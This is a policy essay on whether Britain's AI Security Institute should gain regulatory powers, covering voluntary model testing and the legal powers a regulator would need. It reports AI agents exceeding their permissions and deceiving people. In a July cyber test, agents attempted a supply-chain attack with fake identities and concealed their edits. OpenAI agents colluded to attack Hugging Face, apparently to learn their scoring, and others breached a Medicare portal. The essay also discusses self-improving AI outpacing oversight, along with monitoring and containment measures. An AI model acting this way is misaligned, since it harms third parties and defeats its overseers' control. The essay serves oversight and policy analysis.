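# Should the UK's AI Security Institute become a regulator for advanced AI, and should there be an international agency modelled on the IAEA?

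## The AI Security Institute and the promise of a UK law

The AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the British government. Its staff test the most capable AI models for abilities that could endanger the public, often before the developers release them. They can test only what companies agree to hand over. No Act of Parliament created the Institute, and it has no power to demand a model, delay a release or fine anybody. Since 2024, ministers of both main parties have accepted that binding rules for the developers of such models will be needed, but no government has yet introduced a bill.

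Two proposals respond to that gap. One would give the Institute, or a new body, legal powers to regulate AI companies. The other would create an international agency for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA checks what states declare, while national regulators license and inspect nuclear plant operators. An AI agency of the same design would therefore need national regulators beneath it, and Britain does not have one for advanced AI.

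### Regulation by sector

Britain relies on older regulators, each of which deals with AI in its own field. The medicines regulator covers software that helps to diagnose patients, the Financial Conduct Authority covers banks' and insurers' use of AI, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, covers online platforms. In March 2023 the Conservative government made this arrangement its official policy in a white paper, a formal statement of government proposals. It gave the regulators five principles to apply (safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions) but no new powers. The government also planned a central team in Whitehall to watch for risks that no single regulator covered.

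This approach has a good deal in its favour. A wrong answer from a diagnostic tool is a different problem from a wrong answer from a shopping assistant, and the people who understand medical devices already work at the medicines regulator. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the reply by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) to the consultation on the white paper, promised the regulators £10 million for technical skills and asked a number of them to publish their plans for AI by the end of April 2024. The leading AI companies also supported the approach, though their support is perhaps a weaker argument for it.

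The arrangement works fairly well when a product has one purpose. Software that reads X-rays is a medical device, so the regulator can ask its maker for evidence that it works. No single sector regulator covers a general-purpose model. The same model may answer a bank's customers, summarise a patient's notes, write a pupil's essay and find flaws in a power company's software, and each regulator sees only the uses in its own field. The company that trained the model may not operate in any of those fields. DSIT's glossary separated the developers of these models from the "deployers" who offer products and services built on them, and sector regulators mostly have power over the deployers. If the model is faulty, the regulator can go to the bank or the hospital, which did not train it and probably cannot fix it.

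Some dangers also arise before a model is put to any use that a sector regulator would recognise. A model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon is dangerous whoever its customers are, and the danger isn't specific to any sector. A developer may also run a new model inside the company for months before selling it, when there is no product on the market for anyone to inspect.

DSIT conceded much of this in 2024. It said that highly capable general-purpose systems posed a particular challenge to its approach, and argued for targeted, binding requirements on the few organisations that develop them. Existing regulators would continue to make rules for how AI is used.

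Ministers have nevertheless continued to rely on the sector argument. Westminster Brief recorded a Commons exchange in May 2026 in which a minister said that a series of regulations already applies to AI "at the point of use", and that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government bring unregulated chatbots under rules on illegal content. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds objected that the Institute's work before release had not prevented Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, from producing more than three million sexualised images. Her objection was fair, and the case illustrates that testing alone does not prevent harm. But it is weaker evidence about frontier models than it seems, because making such images is a use of AI, and a law about uses can cover it.

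The models at issue are usually called **frontier AI**. For its summit on AI safety in November 2023, the government defined these as models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Because the definition refers to "today's" models, what it covers changes as models improve. A model at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it now, so the definition is useful for deciding what to test next but much less useful for telling a company whether it has a legal duty. DSIT switched to "highly capable general-purpose AI" when it discussed possible duties in 2024. Frontier AI remains a policy term with no settled meaning in law.

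### The Institute's history and place in government

The Institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up in 2023 with an initial £100 million and the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair. On 2 November 2023, as the summit at Bletchley Park closed, Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. The government's press release that day, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, gave its mission as preventing "surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. Its staff would test new models before and after release for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. The government promised that developers would no longer be left to judge the safety of their own models.

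The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI welcomed the new body, as did senior figures at Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. At the summit, leading developers had committed to sharing their most powerful models with governments for testing. Nothing in the plan obliged them to keep that commitment, so they would still decide whether to submit their models.

Labour kept the Institute after coming to power in July 2024. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that its team concentrated on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. He set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and announced closer work with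 the National Cyber Security Centre and the defence ministry's laboratory.

When the Institute launched, ministers included bias and misinformation among the things it would test for. Kyle now assigned bias and discrimination to other parts of the department, which is hard to reconcile with the account that the new name only described what the staff had always done. The narrower focus affects what kind of regulator the Institute could become, because it has built up knowledge of weapons, hacking and the behaviour of the models themselves, but can claim little in employment discrimination or consumer protection.

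DSIT (2026) reported in its accounts for the year to March 2026 that the Institute had grown to more than 100 technical staff, tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and secured access agreements with the major developers. The Institute's funding has come from the department's general settlement with the Treasury, and ministers decide how much it gets.

The Institute also has a higher standing abroad than its size would suggest. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in ten other countries, and several of these use Inspect, the Institute's free software for testing AI models. *Artificial Intelligence* (Lloyd, 2026), a minister's written answer in the House of Lords, adds that the Institute coordinates an international network of these organisations and has cooperation agreements with its American and Singaporean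 counterparts.

Until the summer of 2026 the Institute was part of DSIT. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister on 20 July and broke up that department within two days. Ministers moved responsibility for AI strategy and for the Institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and the cabinet, according to the UK government's fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes*. They also created an AI Taskforce in the prime minister's office to drive overall strategy, which is separate from the 2023 taskforce. On 30 November the Institute's directors published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) on a website whose footer still placed the Institute in DSIT.

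The Institute also has personal ties to the centre of government. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Leung then gave up both full-time posts, for personal reasons, and became the Institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce. Such close ties presumably help the Institute's findings get heard quickly, but they also leave it less independent than people usually expect a regulator to be.

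### What a statutory footing would change

The AI Security Institute has no basis in statute, so ministers were able to found it, rename it, redescribe its work and move it between departments without changing the law. They could close it in the same way.

A body has a **statutory footing** when an Act of Parliament sets out its existence and duties. One example is UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which distributes much of the country's public money for research. UKRI's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-2026* (2026) went before Parliament in July 2026 because the Higher Education and Research Act 2017 requires it, and a minister could not abolish UKRI without persuading Parliament to change that Act. But UKRI is not a regulator, and although it can refuse a university a grant, it has no power to give orders to an AI company.

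A **statutory regulator** is a body that an Act of Parliament empowers to set or enforce binding rules and to penalise those who break them. Ofcom, for example, writes codes of practice for online platforms under the Online Safety Act 2023, and its codes on illegal content came into force in March 2025. It can demand information from a platform, investigate it, and fine it for failing in its duties.

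The distinction matters because British governments have promised a statutory footing for the Institute together with binding rules for developers. An Act could make the Institute as secure as UKRI but leave it as dependent on the companies' goodwill as it is today. It could also create binding rules and have another body enforce them.

### The promised bill

The Conservative policy of 2023 was to do without a new law, but by February 2024 it had shifted. DSIT wrote that every country would ultimately need to legislate on AI once understanding of the risks had matured, and that Britain would do so "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do". It argued that acting too early would deprive the country of some of AI's benefits and make it harder to adapt to new risks. Officials seem to have started work soon afterwards. *The UK is plotting to regulate AI*, a GZERO Media news item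 from that spring, relays a Bloomberg report in which unnamed sources describe a bill in its early stages at DSIT. The Conservatives lost office in July before anything came of it.

Labour's election manifesto had been firmer, pledging "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). The wording softened within weeks. The King's Speech, which the government writes and the monarch reads out, opens each session of Parliament and lists the laws that ministers intend to bring forward. In the July 2024 speech, the new government undertook only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. This did not commit it to a bill in that session, and none appeared.

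The most definite commitment came in January 2025, in the government's reply to a report on AI governance by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) summarises the reply. The government agreed with the committee that Britain needed legislation specific to AI. It said it would "shortly" publish a consultation on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. It also said it would put the Institute on a statutory footing, to strengthen its *voluntary* collaboration with developers. Ministers therefore had in mind something closer to UKRI than to Ofcom for the Institute itself. They left open who would enforce the binding rules.

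A month later Kyle announced the Institute's new name but did not mention the bill. The parliamentary session lasted more than 21 months, until April 2026 (Ghazi, 2026, *What is Before Parliament?*). Bills that haven't passed by the end of a session normally fall unless the government carries them over into the next one, but there was no AI bill to carry over.

The government's next chance to announce an AI bill was the King's Speech of 13 May 2026, the most recent one. *The King's Speech 2026* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), which contains the official text, lists 37 bills on subjects such as steel, railways and an overnight levy on visitors, but none on AI. That is a large programme by recent standards, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies Whitehall. The speech the King read does not contain the words "artificial intelligence".

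AI does feature, but only marginally. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points to the Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let businesses test new products, including AI, in "sandboxes", meaning real-world trials under controlled conditions. This would loosen rules for companies that use AI but would not affect the duties of those that build the largest models. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill turned out to be more important. Ministers had introduced it in November 2025 to raise security standards for essential services and their suppliers, and they carried it over into the new session.

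Burnham inherited that programme from Starmer in July and has not had a King's Speech of his own. He first faced the Commons as prime minister on 1 September (Lawless, 2026, *UK leader Burnham faces lawmakers for first time since taking office*). Sessions usually last about a year, so the next full legislative programme may not come until the spring of 2027. The government could introduce a bill sooner, since a bill does not have to be announced in a King's Speech, but the timetable gives it no incentive to do so.

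The new government gave AI more prominence but was slower to decide on a law. Burnham gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table. In early October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should address. Four days later, Narayan (2026) promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary", but did not name a bill.

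Narayan's speech opened with the factory inspectorate of 1833. The minister said Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, but those laws achieved little until the state had inspectors to enforce them. The comparison is a good one, though Britain has the opposite problem with AI in 2026, because it has more than a hundred technical experts and no law for them to enforce.

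That same month, however, ministers sought some legal power by tabling a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the clause would give the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Until Parliament passes such a measure, the Institute's legal position remains what it was in 2023. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in mid-November, stressed that it still could not compel any company to share a model.

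Parliamentary committees have meanwhile pressed for a full law. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, drawn from both Houses, called for comprehensive AI legislation. The Commons science committee had already argued for a law, and the government had accepted its case twenty months before the September call. The government replied to the human rights committee on 20 November, stressing the continuing role of the existing specialist regulators, which was roughly the white paper's position in 2023.

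Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that on 30 November the prime minister, Burnham, told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees, that common international principles should come before further national legislation. Britain will seek those principles in a "Manchester Compact" during its G20 presidency and aims to reach agreement at the leaders' summit in November 2027. Burnham accepted that the cyber security bill does not fully meet the challenges of AI, and that governments might have to start on safeguards before the summit. The government has set no timetable for an AI bill.

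## What voluntary testing of AI models achieves and where it stops

In May 2026 an MP asked what ministers were doing to make sure companies develop AI responsibly. According to Westminster Brief, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, named the Institute first, ahead of the private AI testing industry and existing regulation. Until Parliament passes a law, much depends on how well the Institute's tests work and what companies choose to do about the results.

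### How a test works

Country News reports that the major developers let the AI Security Institute examine their models under voluntary agreements. The Institute also has a memorandum with Google DeepMind on joint research. A company that stops sharing its models breaks a promise but does not break the law.

A recent example is OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which went on sale in mid-November 2026. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the Institute's staff tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November. The model's cyber safeguards, filters that normally block attempts to use it for hacking, were switched off.

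Testing without the filters is common practice. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, explains that as a "trusted testing partner" the Institute can disable them to see the most a model can do. This is sound, because criminals may find a way round a filter or steal the model. But the results describe the model's underlying abilities and reveal little about the product that the public can buy. Judging the product would require testing the filters as well.

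To test hacking ability, the staff use a **cyber range**, a simulated computer network. They give an AI agent (a model that can take actions on a computer) a task, such as finding a protected file, that it must complete alone over many steps. They repeat the test because the same model may succeed once and fail the next time. They count the successes and record how long each run took and what it cost.

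The Institute works with the developer on what it finds, and chooses what to publish. For GPT-6.2 Astra it published on 1 December, about two weeks after customers began using the model. Parliament has no special access to the findings. In September, Byrne (2026) complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to the Institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that the Institute had left a Commons committee's request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months, then offered a date in the conference recess, when MPs would be away. The Institute may just have been busy, but a regulator that answered to Parliament would find it harder to treat a committee this way.

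If the staff find a serious fault, they tell the company, which decides what to do. There is decent evidence that this gets faults fixed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the technology department's accounts, say that tests before release have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. The evidence that the Institute's findings change whether or when a company releases a model is much weaker, and there is no clear public case of them stopping or delaying a launch. With GPT-6.2 Astra, the findings supported OpenAI's view that the model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability on the company's scale. OpenAI gave it that rating and launched it with the filters on. This may well have been a safe decision, but OpenAI wrote the scale, applied it and chose the safeguards, and no British official had the power to overrule it.

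### What the tests found in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the Institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The Institute had already started to need harder tests. In July, one of its comparisons of an old test range with a new one went badly wrong.

The staff ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in all. They switched the filters off and gave the agents open internet access, since a human attacker would have it too. On 28 July the Institute's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent running on Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, was trying to slip malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. It had invented several people to press the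 project's maintainer to accept the code. When somebody publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless, but the maintainer refused the code.

The staff stopped all the runs within about an hour and went through the records. They found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them, and one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two. The Institute stressed that the great majority of runs went as intended. That is true across all 122, but nine of the 43 runs that used Mythos 5, or about one in five, included unsanctioned actions. This rate is hard to interpret because the runs affected one another. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, and later agents found and used them.

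The Institute accepted part of the blame. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt had led the agent to treat the task as impossible to complete within bounds, although in others it misbehaved even though a proper solution was available. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out in its account of the technical report that nobody had told the agents what they must not do on the internet. No system monitored the runs live. The Institute admitted that it had not reviewed its policy on internet access quickly enough as models improved. It found no real-world harm, and could not establish how far the agent had believed the exercise was fictional.

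By September the staff had a safer way to look for the same behaviour. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test, carried out before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, in which other language models simulated the entire outside world, so the model could not attack anyone real. GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or the older GPT-5.5 did, and again created fake identities. The simulation makes the test somewhat less realistic, because a model may act differently if it picks up signs that its surroundings are simulated.

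The hardest range so far is Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure. The Institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the government's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike in earlier ranges, the builders did not plant a weak route for models to find. The purpose, according to the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), was to see whether a model could find and exploit a way into such a network by itself.

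GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 attempts. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra, released earlier in the autumn, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two newer models formed hypotheses, tested them and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour the Institute had not seen in its ranges before. De Zoete wrote that the staff had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

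Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives good reasons not to read too much into this. A mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start, and the simulated company had no security team watching its network. A real company's defenders might notice an intruder long before 15 hours. Still, the same flaws cannot explain the difference between April and November. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls that difference a rapid advance, which seems fair.

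The Institute can test open-weight models without any company's consent, because anyone can download them. It found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, could hack about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the present gap holds, open-weight models as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra will be released between March and June 2027, and users will be able to remove any filters. The Institute can test such a model only after its release, when nobody can withdraw it.

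### Where cooperation stops

On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep their new models from the Institute until American agencies had tested them. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. A senior American official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. A Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), adds that Washington wanted to secure American systems first.

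That is an understandable aim for an American government. For Britain it meant that the Institute had no early look at models already on the market. Its staff could presumably have used them like any other customer, but with the filters on and no head start over criminals. Access returned after 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relays a Telegraph report of 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. No quarrel between the Institute and the companies caused the interruption, and British ministers had no legal means of ending it.

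Companies have also broken promises when no foreign government asked them to. In July 2025 a member of the House of Lords recalled that Google, among others, had agreed at the Bletchley summit not to release a frontier model without a safety card, a document that explains how the model was tested and by whom. Google then released Gemini 2.5 in March 2025 without one. According to Westminster Brief's record of the exchange, the minister agreed that safety was very important and described the Institute's cooperation with companies. Releasing a model without a safety card is far less serious than releasing a dangerous model, but the promise was easy to keep, and Google faced no penalty in Britain for breaking it.

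Developers also have a large say in what outsiders may publish. On 30 November 2026 the Labour MP Liam Byrne told the prime minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator published on the company's use of AI to keep AI safe (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Anthropic may have had good reasons, since details of a security system help people to defeat it, but readers of the redacted version cannot tell whether it did.

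No AI-specific British rule requires a developer to tell the government when one of its models does something dangerous. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), sent on 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the minister, Narayan, which reporting requirements existed, whether they were adequate, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

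The Institute finds it even harder to see what companies do with their models internally, sometimes for months before a release. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) interviewed the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written with senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. They said that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Chan and Manning are well-placed outsiders, but their testimony doesn't measure how common the problem is. The Institute reached a similar view after its July accident, writing that harm may come from capable agents working in internal research settings as well as from people who misuse public models.

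If the Institute thought a model was too dangerous to sell and its developer disagreed, the developer could sell it anyway. No such dispute seems to have become public, which could mean that the two sides have always agreed or that they have kept their disagreements private.

### The incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyber-attack on its systems. Days later OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). The agents had been taking an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

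It was not the only case. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from Anthropic as well as OpenAI had hacked into companies from internal environments that were supposed to be secure, and that members of Congress had demanded urgent action. Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show how powerful the new tools were. The Institute's own accident makes this hard to believe, because the Institute has no models to sell and the story embarrassed it.

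A British regulator would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. A test before release would not have helped, because the agents were already at work inside OpenAI. The regulator would have needed rules on how developers contain agents during their own experiments, and a way to enforce them on an American company. It would also have had to write those rules before July 2026, which is doubtful. The Institute's own agents began to misbehave on 25 July, nine days after Hugging Face's announcement, in a hacking test with open internet access and nobody monitoring the runs live. Britain's best specialists had not yet tightened their own controls, so a regulator staffed by the same people would probably not have made OpenAI do so.

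After the accident, the Institute decided to require staff to justify internet access each time, to monitor runs as they happen, and to assume that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions. An inspector could check whether a company's laboratory does each of these things. A regulator created today might therefore prevent another such attack, though a regulator in place before the accident would have done little to prevent the first.

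In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

If the portal had been British, a regulator would probably have had no more chance of stopping the breach than it had with Hugging Face. A duty to report would have been more useful. British data protection law already requires organisations that hold personal data to report serious breaches, generally within 72 hours of becoming aware of them, but the victim of a skilled agent may not notice the breach. The developer has records of what its agents did, so it should have a duty to report too. This would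 have shortened the three months only if OpenAI had looked at those records, which suggests that developers also need a duty to monitor their agents.

In late November, hackers forced services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline. Prime Minister Burnham told MPs there was evidence that AI had assisted them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. Some of that increase may come from victims who have learned to look for signs of AI. Whether a regulator could have helped depends on which model the attackers used. A regulator could make a company improve its filters or check its customers, but it could do nothing about an open-weight model that the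 attackers had already downloaded.

### The letter of 29 November

Burnham gave the Liaison Committee those figures on 30 November. In the same session, he read out parts of a four-page letter on the state of AI from the Institute's directors, De Zoete and Burnikell, which had arrived the day before. The prime minister's office published the letter on the afternoon of the session.

In the first passage that Burnham read, the directors wrote that companies were now using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence of this speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far the process would go, including whether AI could ever build more capable AI with no human involvement, which researchers call **recursive self-improvement**. In the second passage, their conclusion, they stressed that they "remain highly uncertain" but believed that if nothing changes, AI could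 improve faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, and that the resulting harm could be significant.

Press coverage made the letter sound a little firmer than this. The Straits Times, using a Reuters report, attributes to the letter the statement that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript Byrne published, those words are Burnham's comment on the passage he had just read.

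The directors were more confident that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence the same techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. People who disagree about where AI is heading could all accept the second claim, because it is about missing evidence. Cotra (2026) had made much the same point in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writing that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on tests of alignment (how far a model's behaviour matches what its makers intend), but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on the tests.

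The letter therefore weakens both sides' arguments. It undermines any minister who treats the Institute's tests as proof that a model is safe, because the Institute's directors do not think such proof exists. It is also a problem for a regulator, which could hardly fail a model on a test that nobody knows how to write. A regulator could more easily judge a model's hacking ability, where the Institute can count break-ins, or a company's conduct, such as whether it monitors its agents.

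Both passages that Burnham read out describe a danger that would begin inside the companies, as they use their models to build the next ones. Voluntary testing covers this part of their work least, but neither passage contains a call for legal powers. Burnham responded with four principles for international discussion. Two of them directly concern the Institute's position: developers should report incidents rapidly, and independent experts, potentially working inside the laboratories, should be able to check how developers manage the risks.

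### The case for the voluntary model

Few governments can examine an unreleased frontier model with its filters off. Britain obtained that access without passing a law, partly by hiring well. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the Institute with attracting first-rate technical staff to government for lower pay than companies offer. Developers have more reason to cooperate with testers who can find faults that their own staff have missed.

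The Institute can also change its methods quickly. It published results from a new, safer kind of test two months after the July accident. Zero Energy took five months to build, and two models beat it at the first attempt. If an Act or a formal code had specified the test that companies must pass, officials would now be consulting on a replacement while developers kept passing a test that no longer measured much. A well-drafted law could avoid this by letting the regulator choose the test, so the argument counts mainly against rigid rules.

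Candour is harder to measure. A company that shows its unfinished work to a research partner might show less to a body that could fine it, and some people argue that enforcement would make the Institute lose the trust it depends on. There are signs of frankness under the present system. The Institute published an unflattering account of its own accident within about a week. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the summer's incidents, as Cotra notes, although no British authority could have required it. Burnham, who spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, told the committee that some people in the industry had become worried and thought intervention was needed. That is also a sign of frankness, but developers who privately ask for intervention are not really arguing to keep the system voluntary.

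The voluntary system survived the American request in September. Diplomacy, or a change of mind in Washington, restored the Institute's access in 17 days, and a British court order against two American companies might well have taken longer and caused more ill feeling. But an interruption of the same length in November could have covered the Institute's whole test of GPT-6.2 Astra and the model's launch, because OpenAI put it on sale about a week after the test began.

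## The legal powers a UK regulator for advanced AI would need

A law replacing the voluntary system would have to settle what officials can demand, from which developers, and what happens when the two sides disagree about a model. In *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the Institute but identified ten gaps in the British arrangements.

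Parliament has already given regulators in other fields powers that would fill most of these gaps. The rules for oil platforms, banks and aircraft suggest how such powers might work for AI and how they might fail.

### Deciding how much risk is acceptable

The committee's list begins with **risk thresholds**, since nobody has defined which harms are acceptable and how much risk is too much. For now each developer decides for itself. OpenAI, for example, rated GPT-6.2 Astra on its own scale as "Critical" for hacking and then launched it. An Act could instead require ministers to set limits in secondary legislation, subject to a vote in Parliament, and require the regulator to judge models against them. The MPs wanted the government to make these decisions and be accountable to Parliament for them. That seems right, because how much danger the public should accept in return for a useful product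 is a political question, and neither the companies nor the testers were elected to decide it.

Some industries have numerical limits on risk. The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, treats a one in 10,000 chance of death per year as roughly the most that an industrial site may impose on a member of the public, and about one in a million as broadly acceptable. Engineers can apply these limits because they have decades of records on how often valves and pipes fail. There are no comparable records for estimating the chance that an AI model will help someone make a pathogen. *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026), notes that experts still disagree about what the risks of AI are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

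A workable limit for AI would therefore probably specify an ability and the protection it requires. For example, the rules might forbid developers from selling a model that can break into a company network by itself unless its filters hold out against expert testers for 40 hours. A regulator could check that, but the number of hours would be somewhat arbitrary, and ministers would have to revise it often.

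The committee also suggested a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. It would resemble the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which makes employers protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable" and leaves them to work out how. The duty would cover dangers that nobody thought to list, though a developer might not learn exactly what it required until a court ruled on it.

### Seeing what companies have built

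The Institute most obviously lacks the power to require **model access**. A regulator could serve a notice requiring a developer to provide a model by a certain date, with its filters off and with enough computing power and technical help to test it properly. Ofcom already has a similar power over online platforms, and for serious failures it can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

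The law would have to define access. The developer could keep the model on its own servers and let the testers connect to it, or it could hand over the **weights**, the file of trained parameters that makes up the model. The weights would give the testers more freedom, but the government would then hold a copy of a very valuable file that foreign intelligence services could target. Testing on the company's servers is safer and probably good enough for most purposes, provided that the law forbids the company to watch the tests and prepare for the next ones. The regulator should also record a digital fingerprint of the model it tested, so that it can tell if the developer releases a different version.

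Ministers may soon have some of this power. According to Smith, the clause they added to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would also let them order developers to run their own tests and impose sanctions on those that refuse. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* dates the amendment to 19 October and describes its purpose more narrowly, as finding out how AI-related security incidents happen and stopping them from recurring. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry are to follow. The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). But the bill is still about cyber security, and would be an odd basis for testing whether a model can help with biological weapons.

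Even with full access, a regulator could not repeat every test a company says it has run. The committee therefore listed **independent verification** of safety claims as a separate gap. Financial regulation offers a good model. If the Financial Conduct Authority doubts what a bank says about its controls, it can make the bank pay for a report by an outside expert the authority has approved. An AI regulator could do the same and receive the full report, including anything the company would want to redact before publication.

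The weak point is the supply of experts. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, many of them have worked for the developers, and an auditor who hopes for repeat business has a reason to be lenient. The committee reasonably hopes that AI assurance will become a valuable British export, but an industry that grows by selling to the companies it checks will also need oversight. Ministers have shown little enthusiasm for compulsory assessments. When an MP asked in April 2026 about requiring them before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities, Narayan replied that the government believed the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. That answer leaves room for an exception for the few most capable models, which the MP had asked about.

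**Internal deployment** is the area that would be least familiar to a regulator. The committee groups this gap with training and "enforceable containment", meaning rules that keep a model inside the systems where its developer has put it. A developer might have to notify the regulator before a large training run, and again before letting the finished model work as an agent on the developer's own computers. It would also have to keep records of what its agents did and adopt controls like those the Institute introduced after its own accident, such as live monitoring.

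These rules are fairly easy to write for a finished model, but developers' researchers also use half-trained versions every day, and a regulator that required a notice about each one would receive too many to handle. It would be better to require notice of particular events, such as the first time a model can change the company's own code without a person approving each change. Companies would still fight over every detail, because the regulator would be asking about the most secret part of their business, and most of the laboratories concerned are outside Britain.

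### Evidence before release and reports afterwards

The committee's summary describes the fifth gap as the absence of "safety-proof evidence" before release, but the chapter itself is titled "Pre-release safety evidence". A law could require developers to supply evidence of safety, but not proof. Even the Institute's directors cannot say whether today's safety techniques will be adequate for much stronger models, so no developer could honestly supply it.

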